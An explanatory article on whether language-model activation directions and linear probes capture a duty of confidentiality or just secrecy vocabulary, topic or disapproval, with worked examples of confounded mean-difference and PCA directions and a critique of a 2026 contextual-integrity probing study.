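# Do language models represent privacy and confidentiality, or only the vocabulary of secrecy?

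## Privacy, secrecy and what it means to represent them

A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. To produce each piece, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record and search for patterns. Some have begun to do this for privacy. They give a model descriptions of proper and improper disclosures, or prompts about keeping and sharing secrets, and look for a pattern in the activations that distinguishes the two kinds. Such a pattern is often easy to find, but it is harder to tell what it represents, because texts about confidences also tend to contain words like "secret" and "confidential", to deal with illness, sex or money, and to describe somebody behaving badly. A pattern that tracked any one of these could sort the texts just as well as one that tracked confidentiality itself.

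### Secrets, confidences and proper flows

In everyday speech, people don't clearly distinguish secrecy, confidentiality and privacy. The psychologist Slepian (2024) defines secrecy as an intention to hold specific information back from one or more people, so someone who cheats on a partner and immediately decides to say nothing has a secret before anybody asks a question. To distinguish secrecy from privacy, Slepian gives the example of a person who may not want to discuss their sex life at work, even though the fact that they have one need not be a secret.

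Confidentiality requires at least two people. One tells the other something, and the listener then has a duty not to pass it on. *Privacy's Other Path* (Richards and Solove, 2007) traces the legal history of this duty and distinguishes confidentiality, which covers what people share in trust, from secrecy, which covers what they hide. The scope of the duty depends partly on the country. English courts have held a spouse, a lover and a friend liable for breach of confidence, while the prevailing American view, according to Richards and Solove, was that people who share secrets take the risk of betrayal. *Bok on Confidentiality* (Lee) quotes the philosopher Sissela Bok as saying that the duty applies only "under certain circumstances".

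Privacy is the broadest of the three ideas and has the most competing definitions. Much of the research on language models relies on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as the fit between a flow of information from one party to another and the norms of its context. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) stresses that the theory does not presume that flows should be stopped. American taxpayers must tell the Internal Revenue Service what they earn, and landlords expect to hear about a tenant's finances. In her view, nobody in these cases gives up privacy in exchange for something else, because the flows are already appropriate.

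Judging a flow under the theory requires five parameters: the data subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the information type and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes). *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) gives an example in which Steve tells only his close friend Nancy about his struggles with his sexual orientation, and Nancy then repeats it to Bob.

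| Parameter | Steve tells Nancy | Nancy tells Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Steve | Steve |
| Sender | Steve | Nancy |
| Recipient | Nancy, a close friend | Bob, a third party |
| Information type | Sexual orientation | Sexual orientation |
| Transmission principle | Steve's own choice, in confidence | Without Steve's consent |

The verdict changes from the first column to the second because the sender, the recipient and the terms change. The information is no more sensitive in the second column.

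Transmission principles are the least familiar of the five parameters, and Nissenbaum considers their number unlimited. Examples include consent, "in confidence", "required by law", "buy" and "sell". She also insists on specifying every parameter, because a description that omits one is ambiguous. For instance, the test prompt "A coworker mentions Jordan's illness to a manager" has no settled answer until the reader knows whether Jordan agreed.

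Private information can be shared properly, as when a doctor passes a patient's diagnosis to a consulting specialist. Hardly anyone would call the diagnosis public, yet US law lets a doctor disclose it for treatment, including to consult another provider, without the patient's authorization, according to *Does HIPAA permit doctors to share patient information for treatment without authorization*, a guidance page from the federal health department (HHS). Wang and colleagues match this case with one in which the same doctor discusses the same diagnosis in casual conversation at a dinner party. In *6.6.3 Privacy*, a section of Bit by Bit, a guide for social researchers, the doctor instead sells the records to a marketing company. A rule based on the sensitivity of the topic would treat all three disclosures alike.

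The norms do not always settle whether a flow of information is appropriate, though. Under the procedure in Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, a flow may conform to the norms, depart from one, or fall into a gap that no norm covers. Even a departure is only a presumptive violation. Nissenbaum allows that the purposes of healthcare may justify passing a patient's information to public health officials against the patient's wishes. An experimenter can therefore safely label the dinner-party prompt "inappropriate", but the label is much less reliable when no norm covers the flow or a departure may be justified.

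### What researchers read inside a model

A model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on how these networks work, describes each layer as reading from a token's running vector, called the residual stream, and adding its result back to it. The attention mechanism in each layer also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens. By the later layers, the vector at the last token can therefore carry information about the whole prompt, including who confided in whom, who is asking and what the question was.

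Researchers therefore often measure the model's activations at that last token, which captures its state before it has written anything. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes this practice and a common alternative, averaging the activations over the words of the model's reply, which captures the concept as the model expresses it. Two experiments on "the same" concept may therefore be measuring different moments.

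An activation direction can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, where each prompt's vector is a point. If the points for private prompts lie mostly to one side of the points for public prompts, an arrow from one group to the other is a direction along which the two differ. Researchers commonly compute it by subtracting one group's average from the other's. To score a new prompt, they multiply its vector by the arrow, number by number, and add up the products. A high total means that the prompt lies far along the arrow. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that earlier researchers had found such directions for concepts and behaviours including honesty, truthfulness and the refusal of harmful requests.

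A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how to predict a label from activations. Most probes are linear, which means they compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector and convert it into a probability. The researcher trains the probe on some prompts and tests it on others. A good score shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. However, the probe is not part of the model, and the model may never use that information.

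The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Three private prompts and three public ones make nine private-public pairs. If the probe scores the private prompt higher in eight of them, its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ordering gives 1.0, and a value well below 0.5 means the probe ranks those prompts backwards. AUROC measures only the order, so it doesn't show what the probe used to produce it. If every private prompt contained the word "confidential" and no public prompt did, a plain text search for that word would also score 1.0.

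In steering, the researcher intervenes in the model instead of only observing it. The researcher replaces the residual-stream vector **h** at some layer with **h** + α**v** while the model runs, where **v** is the direction and α sets the strength of the push, and checks whether the output changes. If the push makes a model stop repeating a friend's diagnosis, the direction has some causal effect on what the model writes, which a probe score alone cannot establish. But the effect may not depend on an understanding of confidentiality, since a push toward refusing requests in general would also protect the diagnosis. The theory behind the method is also unfinished. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) states that "it is unclear precisely why activation steering methods work" before offering its own model.

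### Four hypotheses about a "privacy direction"

If a researcher found a direction that separates improper disclosures from proper ones almost perfectly, at least four hypotheses would explain the result.

(a) The direction may track secrecy wording. People who write about confidences use words and phrases such as "secret", "private" and "don't tell anyone", and a model trained on a lot of such writing is likely to represent them. The result would be a lexical representation, an internal state that depends on which words occur, regardless of the situation they describe.

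(b) It may track a topic or genre, such as medicine or gossip. Topic and permission are distinct in theory, and models also handle them differently in practice. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, had six models label the documents of an invented clinic, first by how sensitive the contents were and then by which roles in the clinic might receive them. The models assigned the right level of sensitivity on 78 to 86 percent of documents, but in the worst case reproduced the list of permitted recipients on only 23 percent. Some of that gap surely comes from the task, since a list offers more ways to go wrong than a single grade, and a document shows its subject matter but not necessarily the clinic's access rules. Still, a system can evidently be good at recognising sensitive material and poor at working out who may have it.

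(c) The direction may track general disapproval. Wang and colleagues wrapped their matched pairs in a question asking whether a practice is "acceptable or unacceptable from a privacy perspective", and took their reading at the end of the question. A model about to answer "unacceptable" could be in much the same state whether the story involved a privacy violation or shoplifting. Bok argued that secrecy and wrongdoing are separable in principle. Lee, in *Bok*, quotes her view that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does. Slepian's examples of secrets include marriage proposals and surprises, which people tend to find energizing to keep.

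(d) The direction may track the duty of confidentiality itself, that is, whether one person in the situation described should not pass certain information to another. It would then respond to whatever creates or lifts that duty, such as a promise, consent or a change of recipient, but not to a change in vocabulary alone. If the model also used this direction to decide what to write, it would have a semantic representation of confidentiality.

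Hypotheses (b) and (c) can also involve real meaning. A direction might track illness or wrongdoing through any number of paraphrases. Rewording the prompts can therefore rule out (a) without favoring (d) over (b) or (c).

Single sentences can distinguish between the hypotheses. In the table, "yes" means a direction of that kind should give the sentence a high score. Medicine is the example topic.

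| Sentence | (a) Wording | (b) Topic | (c) Disapproval | (d) Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baker taught the whole class the secret of good bread. | yes | no | no | no |
| The lecture covered the symptoms of depression. | no | yes | no | no |
| The driver ran a red light outside the school. | no | no | yes | no |
| Sam has shown Tom the ring he means to give Ana on Saturday, and Tom is having lunch with Ana today. | no | no | no | yes |
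| Over dinner, a friend repeats Alex's diagnosis to the other guests. | no | yes | yes | yes |

The phrase "the secret of good bread" uses the word "secret" but involves no duty of confidentiality. The dinner sentence involves such a duty without using secrecy wording, so it distinguishes (a) from (d). But it is also about medicine and shows somebody behaving badly, so a high score on it would fit three hypotheses. The sentence about Sam's ring avoids these two problems. It contains no secrecy wording and nobody at the lunch has done anything wrong, yet any competent reader knows what Tom must not say. A sceptic could object that engagements are a common subject of gossip. Changing "means to give" to "gave" and "on Saturday" to "last Saturday" tests this objection, because it removes the duty but keeps the people and the subject the same.

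The ring example also shows that (d) is ambiguous, because Tom has a duty but has not broken it. A direction built from past disclosures might respond only to breaches, in which case the lunch would score low until Tom gave the secret away. That would still be a state about confidentiality, but a narrower one than knowing when to keep quiet.

The four hypotheses do not exclude one another, so the useful question about any direction is how much of its score each one accounts for. A direction is a combination of thousands of numbers, and it can be partly about a word and partly about a duty. Suppose, as a rough simplification, that a prompt's score is *aW* + *bT* + *cD* + *dC*. *W*, *T*, *D* and *C* are each 1 or 0, depending on whether secrecy wording, the topic, grounds for disapproval and a duty of confidentiality are present, and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the weights the direction gives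 them. If all four are present in every private training prompt and absent from every public one, the two groups differ by *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and we cannot tell from these prompts how that total divides. A direction with nine tenths of its weight on the word and one tenth on the duty would separate them exactly as well as a direction with those proportions reversed, but the two directions would rank the bread and the ring in opposite orders.

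## How paired prompts produce a direction, and what else gets into it

How much a direction reflects words about secrecy rather than a duty of confidentiality depends on the prompts the researcher writes and the formula that turns the model's activations on those prompts into a direction. The formula contains no definition of confidentiality, so it picks up any difference between the two sets of prompts.

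### From pairs to a vector

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for breaches of confidence. She writes *N* pairs of prompts, each with one breach and one harmless disclosure, runs them through the model, and saves each prompt's residual-stream vector at one layer and one token. Pair *i* gives a vector **h**ᵢ⁺ for the breach and **h**ᵢ⁻ for the harmless disclosure. Their difference is **d**ᵢ = **h**ᵢ⁺ − **h**ᵢ⁻.

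The simplest direction is the average of these differences:

**v** = (1/*N*) Σ **d**ᵢ

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean difference between paired activations is the single vector **v** that minimizes the average squared distance between **h**ᵢ⁻ + **v** and **h**ᵢ⁺, where **h**ᵢ⁻ is the activation for a harmless prompt and **h**ᵢ⁺ is the activation for its breach partner. The theorem covers any set of pairs, including badly written ones. If every breach prompt is also longer than its partner, the best vector includes any effect that length has on the activations.

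Another common method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a cloud of points is most spread out. Applied to the paired differences, it returns the vector **u** of length 1 that maximises

(1/*N*) Σ (**u** · (**d**ᵢ − **v**))²

The **v** in this formula is the mean difference from above. Ordinary PCA first subtracts it, a step called centring, and this causes a problem.

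A logistic probe ignores the pairing and treats each prompt on its own:

P(breach | **h**) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts **w** and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels, and **w** is then used as the direction. Im and Li show that the first training step points close to the mean difference. The probe starts by giving every prompt a probability of one half, so it is equally wrong about all of them. The first update to **w** therefore amounts to adding the breach vectors and subtracting the harmless ones. Later steps give more weight to the prompts the probe still gets wrong, and **w** can move away from **v**.

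Subtraction removes what the two members of a pair share. If both mention a doctor and a diagnosis, the model's response to them largely cancels. Anything that varies with the label remains, whether or not the researcher meant it to vary.

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), points out that the mean difference doesn't depend on how the prompts are paired, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. The researcher could shuffle all the partners after writing them and get the same **v**. Pairing still helps because it makes her put the same doctors and diagnoses into both sets of prompts. With PCA of the differences, the result depends heavily on which prompts are paired.

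### A worked example of a confounded direction

A hypothetical model has only two relevant axes, which are perpendicular. Secrecy wording moves the activations 4 units along one axis, a breached duty moves them 1 unit along the other, and the effects add. The researcher has 100 breach prompts, 90 of which contain secrecy wording, and 100 harmless prompts, 10 of which do. The numbers are invented, but this kind of imbalance arises when people write about confidences in the usual way.

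The average breach prompt is at (3.6, 1) and the average harmless one is at (0.4, 0), so the mean difference is (3.2, 1). A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that they are perpendicular. The mean difference has a cosine of 0.95 with the wording axis and 0.30 with the duty axis, so it mostly reflects wording, even though the researcher was looking for duty.

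To score prompts, she scales the arrow to length 1 and multiplies as before:

| Prompt | Number | Activation (wording, duty) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach, with secrecy wording | 90 | (4, 1) | 4.1 |
| Harmless, with secrecy wording | 10 | (4, 0) | 3.8 |
| Breach, without secrecy wording | 10 | (0, 1) | 0.3 |
| Harmless, without secrecy wording | 90 | (0, 0) | 0.0 |

A harmless prompt that contains the word scores 3.8, and a breach without it scores 0.3. Yet the AUROC on these 200 prompts is 0.99, because the direction gets only 100 of the 10,000 breach-harmless comparisons wrong. Those 100 are between the ten breaches without the word and the ten harmless prompts with it. A fresh test set written in the same style would give about the same result. If the word instead appeared in 10 breaches and 90 harmless prompts, the same direction would have an AUROC of 0.19.

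A feature's effect size counts twice, once when the researcher builds the direction and again when she scores a prompt along it. The feature's contribution to the score is therefore proportional to its squared effect size times the gap in its frequency between the two piles of prompts. That product is 4² × 0.8 = 12.8 for wording and 1² × 1 = 1 for duty.

Balancing the wording removes the fault. If the same number of prompts in each pile contain the word, the mean difference is (0, 1), and every breach outscores every harmless prompt. But the balance has to be close. If the word's effect is four times as large as the duty's, a gap of 7 prompts in 100 between the piles is enough to make a harmless prompt with the word score higher than a breach without it.

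A trained probe might do better, because it can learn from the exceptions. Linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of the logistic probe that Braun also uses, takes the mean difference and shrinks it along axes where prompts with the same label vary a lot. In the example the wording varies within each pile, since ten prompts in each break the pattern. If every activation also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 unit on both axes, the analysis gives a direction proportional to (1.31, 1). This is much less lopsided than (3.2, 1), but it still ranks the harmless prompt with the word above the breach without it. It ranks them correctly only when the noise falls below about 0.35 units. If every breach prompt contains the word and no harmless one does, there are no exceptions to learn from, and the result is (4, 1), the same as the mean difference.

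### Why centring matters

PCA does worse on the same data. Every pair contains one breach and one harmless prompt, so every paired difference is 1 on the duty axis. PCA subtracts the mean, which turns those ones into zeros. Only the wording still varies from pair to pair, so the first principal component is (1, 0), which lies entirely along the wording axis.

In the extreme case, all the differences are the same vector. Im and Li note that the first principal component is then undefined, because the differences have no variance. Real activations always vary a little, so the software still returns a direction, based only on that remaining variation. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022), a study of PCA in general, shows that centring subtracts the outer product of the mean with itself from the matrix that PCA analyses. If the strongest component before centring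 lies along the mean, centring removes it and the next component becomes the first.

The remedy is to randomise the order within pairs. If the researcher computes breach minus harmless for half of the pairs and harmless minus breach for the rest, the shared shift appears as +**v** in one half and −**v** in the other. The differences then average close to zero, so centring removes almost nothing, and PCA can find the shift because it now adds to the spread.

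Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) do something similar in *Representation Engineering*, the paper that popularised this use of PCA. For behaviours such as lying, which they call functions, they multiply the difference for pair *i* by (−1)ⁱ, which reverses every other difference. For concepts such as truthfulness, they pair the prompts at random without labels, so either prompt in a pair may have more of the concept. They then scale the differences, run PCA, and use labelled examples to decide which end of the resulting line is positive.

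Later implementations vary. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers a version that subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members, so every pair yields +**d**ᵢ/2 and −**d**ᵢ/2 and the mean is exactly zero. It also offers PCA on the raw differences, all taken in the same order, which is safe only if the PCA routine does not centre its input. Wang and colleagues, in their study of privacy norms, describe the risky combination of taking the differences in a fixed order and then mean-centring them.

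Even with the order randomised, PCA returns the direction of largest spread, which may not be the concept. In the balanced version of the example, half the prompts in each pile have the wording. If the researcher pairs them without regard to wording, only the breach has the word in about a quarter of the pairs, only the harmless prompt has it in another quarter, and the two agree in the rest. The average squared difference is then 8 on the wording axis and 1 on the duty axis, so PCA returns the wording axis, even though the mean difference of the same prompts is exactly (0, 1), the duty axis. For PCA to return the duty axis, the researcher has to match the wording within each pair, so that both prompts have it or neither does.

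Im and Li compared the methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model from Meta. They steered it on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, and the mean difference gave the highest accuracy on all seven. For refusal it reached 90 percent, against 80 for a classifier's direction and 64 for PCA of differences. When they plotted the activations for another behaviour, accepting correction from humans, the two groups differed along a line almost perpendicular to the PCA direction. They attribute this to the direction of greatest variance differing from the direction of the behaviour. However, the same pattern would appear if PCA had subtracted the mean difference, and the PCA formula they print does not alternate the signs of the differences to prevent this. Their test may therefore have put PCA at a greater disadvantage than Zou and colleagues' own method would.

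### What each kind of pair leaves in

The choice of formula matters less than the choice of pairs, since no formula can separate two things that always change together. Researchers who want a privacy or secrecy direction could write at least four kinds of pair:

| Kind of pair | Example | What else changes with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed instructions | "Keep this secret." / "Share this." | The words of the instruction; whether the model is about to hold back or talk |
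| Word swap | "The merger plan is confidential." / "The merger plan is public." | The swapped word |
| Recipient swap | "The doctor described Alex's illness to the specialist." / "… to the dinner guests." | Who the recipients are; the setting they suggest |
| Whole-scenario rewrite | A friend gives away a confidence. / A friend passes on a message as asked. | Potentially anything: length, tone, topic, how badly somebody behaves |

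Opposed instructions are the easiest paired prompts to produce in bulk. To extract a direction for honesty, Zou and colleagues told a model to pretend to be "an honest" or "a dishonest" person and attached the same statement to both versions. The equivalent for secrecy would keep the information the same and change only whether the model is told to keep or share it. But a model can obey "keep this secret" by refusing to answer in general, so the resulting direction may reflect general refusal rather than a duty of confidentiality.

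Instruction pairs can also make a direction look better defined than it is. Braun built steering vectors for 36 behaviours from up to 500 pairs each, and measured how many pairs each vector needed to stabilise. When the prompts contained instructions and no answer was filled in, ten pairs were usually enough to give a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one from the full set. Repeating the same instruction in every pair would also produce this agreement, so it does not show that the model has a crisp representation of the behaviour. These vectors also did not steer clearly better than those from other prompts.

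Changing "confidential" to "public" changes both the duty of confidentiality and the word in every pair, so the two are completely confounded. Word swaps are more useful as a control, when the duty stays the same. For example, the difference between "the secret of good bread" and "the art of good bread" should contain the word and nothing about confidences.

Recipient swaps seem the best of the four, because they need no secrecy wording and keep the topic fixed. But if specialists are always the proper recipients and dinner guests the improper ones across the whole set, a direction that distinguishes clinics from parties will sort the pairs perfectly. Researchers can reduce this problem by using many recipients and by making the same person a proper recipient in one story and an improper one in another. For example, an employer may need to know that Jordan will be away until Monday, but not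 what Jordan is being treated for. Wang and colleagues' matched pairs change the terms of the disclosure along with the recipient, so they are not pure recipient swaps.

A careful writer who rewrites the whole scenario can make sure that no single word predicts the label, but may introduce many weaker cues. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) warn in *AutoLexSteer* that positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax, answer format and task framing, and that the direction may encode these differences instead of the concept. For privacy, the direction may also encode general disapproval, because a story about a betrayal tends to dwell on it.

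Careful matching can therefore narrow the list of explanations for a direction. Varying wording and duty independently, in a crossed design, narrows it further.

### Building a direction for a single word

Wang, Cowley and colleagues tried to find a direction for one word and nothing else, which is the reverse of what a privacy researcher wants. Their prompts, based on the game of hangman, ask the model to guess a word from clues. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", they use lists such as "money, finance, teller, account", which points to "bank", and "money, finance, bonds, reserve", which points to "treasury". The shared clues keep the subject constant, and the others distinguish the two words. The direction is the mean difference between the last-token activations for the two kinds of list.

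OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and many of them were faulty. Some lists for "bank" contained "bank", and some for "teacher" contained "teaching". One side might consist of single nouns while the other contained whole definitions, in which case the vector would encode the difference in format. The researchers therefore applied four filters in turn:

- A fixed set of rules rejects a pair if any clue is one of the two words, a variant of it or a near-synonym, if a clue is as vague as "thing" or "place", or if the lists differ in length by more than two tokens.
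- GPT-4o then checks six points, including whether the shared clues fit both words, whether either word has leaked into the lists and whether the lists are balanced in style.
- A logistic probe tries to tell the positive lists from the negative ones, and the researchers drop contrasts on which its AUROC is below 0.70.
- The last filter merges near-duplicates.

About 130 of the 500 pairs survived. A privacy dataset could use most of these checks, with "secret" and "confidential" on the list of banned words. The probe filter is riskier because it keeps the contrasts that the model separates easily, and in the worked example the model separates differences in wording most easily. This is harmless for researchers looking for a direction that represents the vocabulary of secrecy, but if they want one that represents a duty of confidentiality, the filter could keep the pairs they should throw out.

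The resulting directions worked fairly well on Llama-3.1-8B, another small model from Meta. GPT-4o rated how far steering had shifted each sentence's ending toward the target word, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.28 when the sentence already suggested the target, 0.66 when it suggested the neighbouring word, and 0.18 when it suggested something unrelated. Subtracting the words' starting vectors instead scored 0.43, compared with 1.28. In one example, the unsteered model ended a sentence about taking a crash victim to the nearest medical facility with "hospital", and the steered model ended it with "clinic".

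The prompts never contained the target word, which matters for confidentiality because leaving a word out of the prompts does not keep it out of the direction. Clues alone can evoke it. A set of breach stories full of whispers, promises and lowered voices might well yield a direction toward writing "secret" even if the word never appeared, and a text search of the prompts would not catch this. The direction would also still work after some changes of wording, since Wang, Cowley and colleagues found that directions averaged over several neighbouring words also worked, more weakly, on neighbours they had left out. They take this as a sign that related word meanings overlap inside the model, so calling these directions lexical would be too simple. But representing what a word means is different from representing who owes confidentiality to whom. Their fifteen targets included "betrayal" and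 "responsibility", the latter with "duty" as a neighbour. A model can have a usable direction for each of these words and still fail to work out that Tom mustn't mention the ring.

The team also applied the method to behaviour. A direction built from clue lists for "refusal" made the model decline harmful requests more often than one built from multiple-choice items about refusing. On the same scale, the model scored 0.46 without steering, 1.36 with the multiple-choice direction and 1.66 with the clue-list direction. The clue-list direction also caused less unwanted refusal on harmless requests. The team calls these results preliminary, and they had to pick the contrasting words by hand. If the results hold, a change in behaviour under steering cannot by itself rule out that the direction began as the meaning of a word.

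### Which token to read

Even with the same prompts and formula, the direction depends on which token the researcher reads. A token's vector reflects only that token and the ones before it. In the recipient swap above, the two prompts are identical up to "to the", so the difference between their vectors is exactly zero until the recipient appears. At "guests" the difference is large, but part of it comes from the word itself. Researchers can avoid this by ending both prompts with the same sentence and reading the last token. That token starts with the same vector in both prompts, so any difference must come from what attention has carried forward from earlier in the prompt, which could be a judgement about the disclosure or the information that the word "guests" occurred.

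The last token has its own problem because the model is preparing its answer there. Zou and colleagues compared it with the token that names the concept, in a task where a model had to say which of two scenarios was happier. They then added a misleading hint about the answer. On the smallest Llama 2 chat model they tested, the hint reduced accuracy from 79.2 to 67.8 percent when read from the last token, but only from 76.5 to 74.6 percent when read from the word "happiness" in the question. The hint presumably lowered accuracy more at the last token because it also affects the answer the model is forming there. On a set of science questions, however, the largest model lost more accuracy at one piece of the word "truthfulness" than at the last token.

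Braun's comparison shows roughly how much prompt format and token position together can change a direction. He trained vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt, with or without an instruction, worked examples and a filled-in answer. He read the activations at the answer token if the prompt included the answer, and otherwise at the last token before it. The cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, with the most similar prompts giving 0.61 to 0.86. The lowest values came from comparing prompts with and without a filled-in answer. Braun suggests this is because producing an answer takes different computations from producing whatever follows it. Even 0.07 is probably more than chance, since two random vectors in this model's 4,096 dimensions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. But two vectors with so little in common can hardly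 both be the single direction for a behaviour, even though the vectors from all seven kinds of prompt steered the model about equally well on average.

The token position where a vector is read also limits which facts relevant to privacy it can reflect. "The doctor described Alex's illness to the guests, at Alex's request" describes a permitted disclosure, but a vector read at "guests" can't reflect the permission, which appears later in the sentence.

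## Probes for privacy norms: the contextual-integrity study

In a study published in April 2026, Wang, Xiong and Shu made the most direct attempt so far to find privacy norms inside language models. They concluded that models represent the norms of contextual integrity. The models still gave secrets away, which the researchers attributed to a mismatch between representation and behavior "rather than missing awareness". Their evidence for awareness comes mainly from probes, so the conclusion depends on what those probes detected.

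### The experiment

The team tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights each: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They generated 500 matched pairs of short scenarios covering ten types of information. In each pair, one scenario describes an appropriate flow of information and the other an inappropriate one. In the pair they print, a doctor discusses Alex's diagnosis of depression either "with a consulting specialist to determine the best treatment plan" or "at a dinner party with friends for casual conversation".

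The team put every scenario in a template that includes a question about whether the practice is acceptable and ends with the unfinished sentence "From a privacy standpoint, this practice is". They trained a linear probe at each layer on the vector at the last token.

The AUROC was about 0.53 in early layers, close to chance, and rose above 0.90 in deep ones. In each of the four models, the probe at the best layer separated the two kinds of flow perfectly. The probes also reached an AUROC of up to 0.84 on scenarios from ConfAIde, an existing privacy benchmark.

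### What distinguishes the two halves of a pair

The printed pair avoids some of the usual faults. Both sentences start with the same seven words, are almost equally long, and contain no secrecy wording, so a probe could not tell them apart by topic or by the word "secret". They differ only in recipient, setting and purpose, which a privacy norm should depend on.

However, the words that describe proper and improper occasions for sharing information also differ, so a classifier that only counts words could learn to tell "consulting", "specialist" and "treatment" from "dinner", "party" and "casual". If the probe succeeds by relying on vocabulary, it is most likely using words like these rather than the vocabulary of secrecy.

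How well a probe could do on all 500 pairs by relying on these phrases depends on how often they recur. If many inappropriate scenarios involve parties, gossip or casual conversation, a random split puts the same phrases into the training and test sets, and a probe that relies on them could still score well. Holding out whole groups of recipients and purposes from training would be a harder test.

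A word-count baseline would show how much of the probe's score vocabulary alone could explain. The researcher trains the same kind of classifier on each scenario's word counts instead of on activations, then compares the scores. The probe's perfect score would be impressive if word counts gave an AUROC of 0.60, but an AUROC of 0.98 would leave almost nothing for a representation of norms to explain. The study's appendices describe two checks on the geometry of the directions but no word-count baseline.

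### The answer forming at the last token

A reading at the last token can pick up the answer the model is preparing, and in this template that answer is itself a privacy verdict, something like "acceptable" or "unacceptable". To choose its next token, a language model multiplies its final vector **h** by a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. If **u**₁ is the stored vector for the first token of "unacceptable" and **u**₂ the one for "acceptable", the model's preference for the first answer is

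**u**₁ · **h** − **u**₂ · **h** = (**u**₁ − **u**₂) · **h**

These models also rescale **h** beforehand, which changes the size of the preference but not which answer is preferred. The expression on the right is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector, which is also what a linear probe computes. A probe on the last layer should therefore be able to do about as well as the model's own answer, whatever the model based that answer on.

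The probe may therefore be an indirect way of getting the model's answer to a question. A model that gives the right verdict on 500 pairs has some grasp of which disclosures people object to, but its ordinary answers would show that without a probe. It would be useful to compare the probe's AUROC with that of the preference in the formula. If the two are about equal, the researchers have found the model's answer, with no sign of separate knowledge about privacy behind it.

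Finding the model's answer also doesn't show how the model reached it. The model might have relied only on the phrase "dinner party", or on a general impression that the doctor was behaving badly. A template with a neutral ending, such as "The conversation took place on a", would reduce the problem because the model would no longer be predicting a verdict at the token the researcher probes.

### Why weak early layers prove little

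The rise from 0.53 to above 0.90 might seem to be evidence against a lexical explanation. Words are in the input from the start, whereas a judgement about a situation takes several layers, so a probe that relied on words should presumably do well in the early layers.

This reasoning fails when every prompt ends with the same word. The last token then starts out identical in all 1,000 prompts, so any probe must score exactly 0.5 before the first layer. Attention has to carry information to that token, whether it is a record of the words "dinner party" or a judgement about the doctor. A low early score therefore shows that little useful information has reached the last token yet, but it doesn't show what kind arrives later.

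To test the lexical explanation in early layers, a researcher would have to measure activations at the words themselves, for example by averaging over all the scenario's tokens. If that average already separated the pairs after one or two layers, the wording alone would probably be enough to explain the result.

### One component or several

Wang and colleagues also ran PCA on the paired differences. The first principal component alone had an AUROC of 0.43, while three components together reached 0.77. They interpret the first component's failure as a finding about privacy, and describe contextual privacy as "not a single direction but a multi-dimensional subspace".

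The probe results don't fit this interpretation. A linear probe also scores prompts along a single direction, given by its weights, and at the best layer that direction separated the pairs perfectly. One direction was therefore enough to separate them, but it was not the first principal component.

The most likely reason is centring, which would have removed the shift that all the pairs share, if the procedure worked as the team describe it. The first component may then reflect something like the type of information. An AUROC of 0.43 is about what one would expect from a direction unrelated to whether a flow is appropriate, and reversing the direction would give 0.57.

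Centring would also allow three components to do better, because the shift between appropriate and inappropriate flows probably varies in size across pairs. If it were 5 units for diagnoses and 3 for shopping habits, subtracting the average of 4 would leave +1 and −1 along the same axis, and a later component could capture that variation.

If the code reversed half of the differences or skipped the centring, there must be another explanation for the 0.43, perhaps that the largest variation in the activations is unrelated to privacy. Either way, a comparison with the mean difference, which retains the shared shift, would help. Without that comparison, the PCA scores are weak evidence about how many dimensions a privacy norm occupies.

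### The subspace selectivity test

The study's most ambitious claim is that information type, recipient and transmission principle have "linearly separable and functionally independent directions" inside the model. For each of these three parameters, the team generated 100 base contexts and wrote five versions of each, changing only that parameter's value, which gave 500 prompts per parameter. In the printed example, a coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic health condition, and Jordan has given explicit permission to share this. The five versions differ only in who asks about it: a consulting specialist, a family member, an employer, a stranger or a journalist.

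The team then ran a three-step test on activations from a layer about three quarters of the way through each model:

1. They used linear discriminant analysis to find the directions that best separate the five values of one parameter. The averages of five groups differ along at most four dimensions, so this gives a four-dimensional subspace for each parameter.
2. They projected the 500 prompts of each parameter onto each of the three subspaces, which reduces a prompt to four numbers.
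3. They trained a classifier to recover the five values from those four numbers, using five-fold cross-validation. This means that they trained it on four fifths of the prompts and tested it on the rest, five times over, until every prompt had been in a test set.

The classifier was always right in a parameter's own subspace, but only 19 to 27 percent accurate in the other parameters' subspaces, where guessing among the five values would give 20 percent. This pattern held in all four models. The models apparently represent the difference between a journalist and a stranger along different dimensions from the difference between a diagnosis and a salary.

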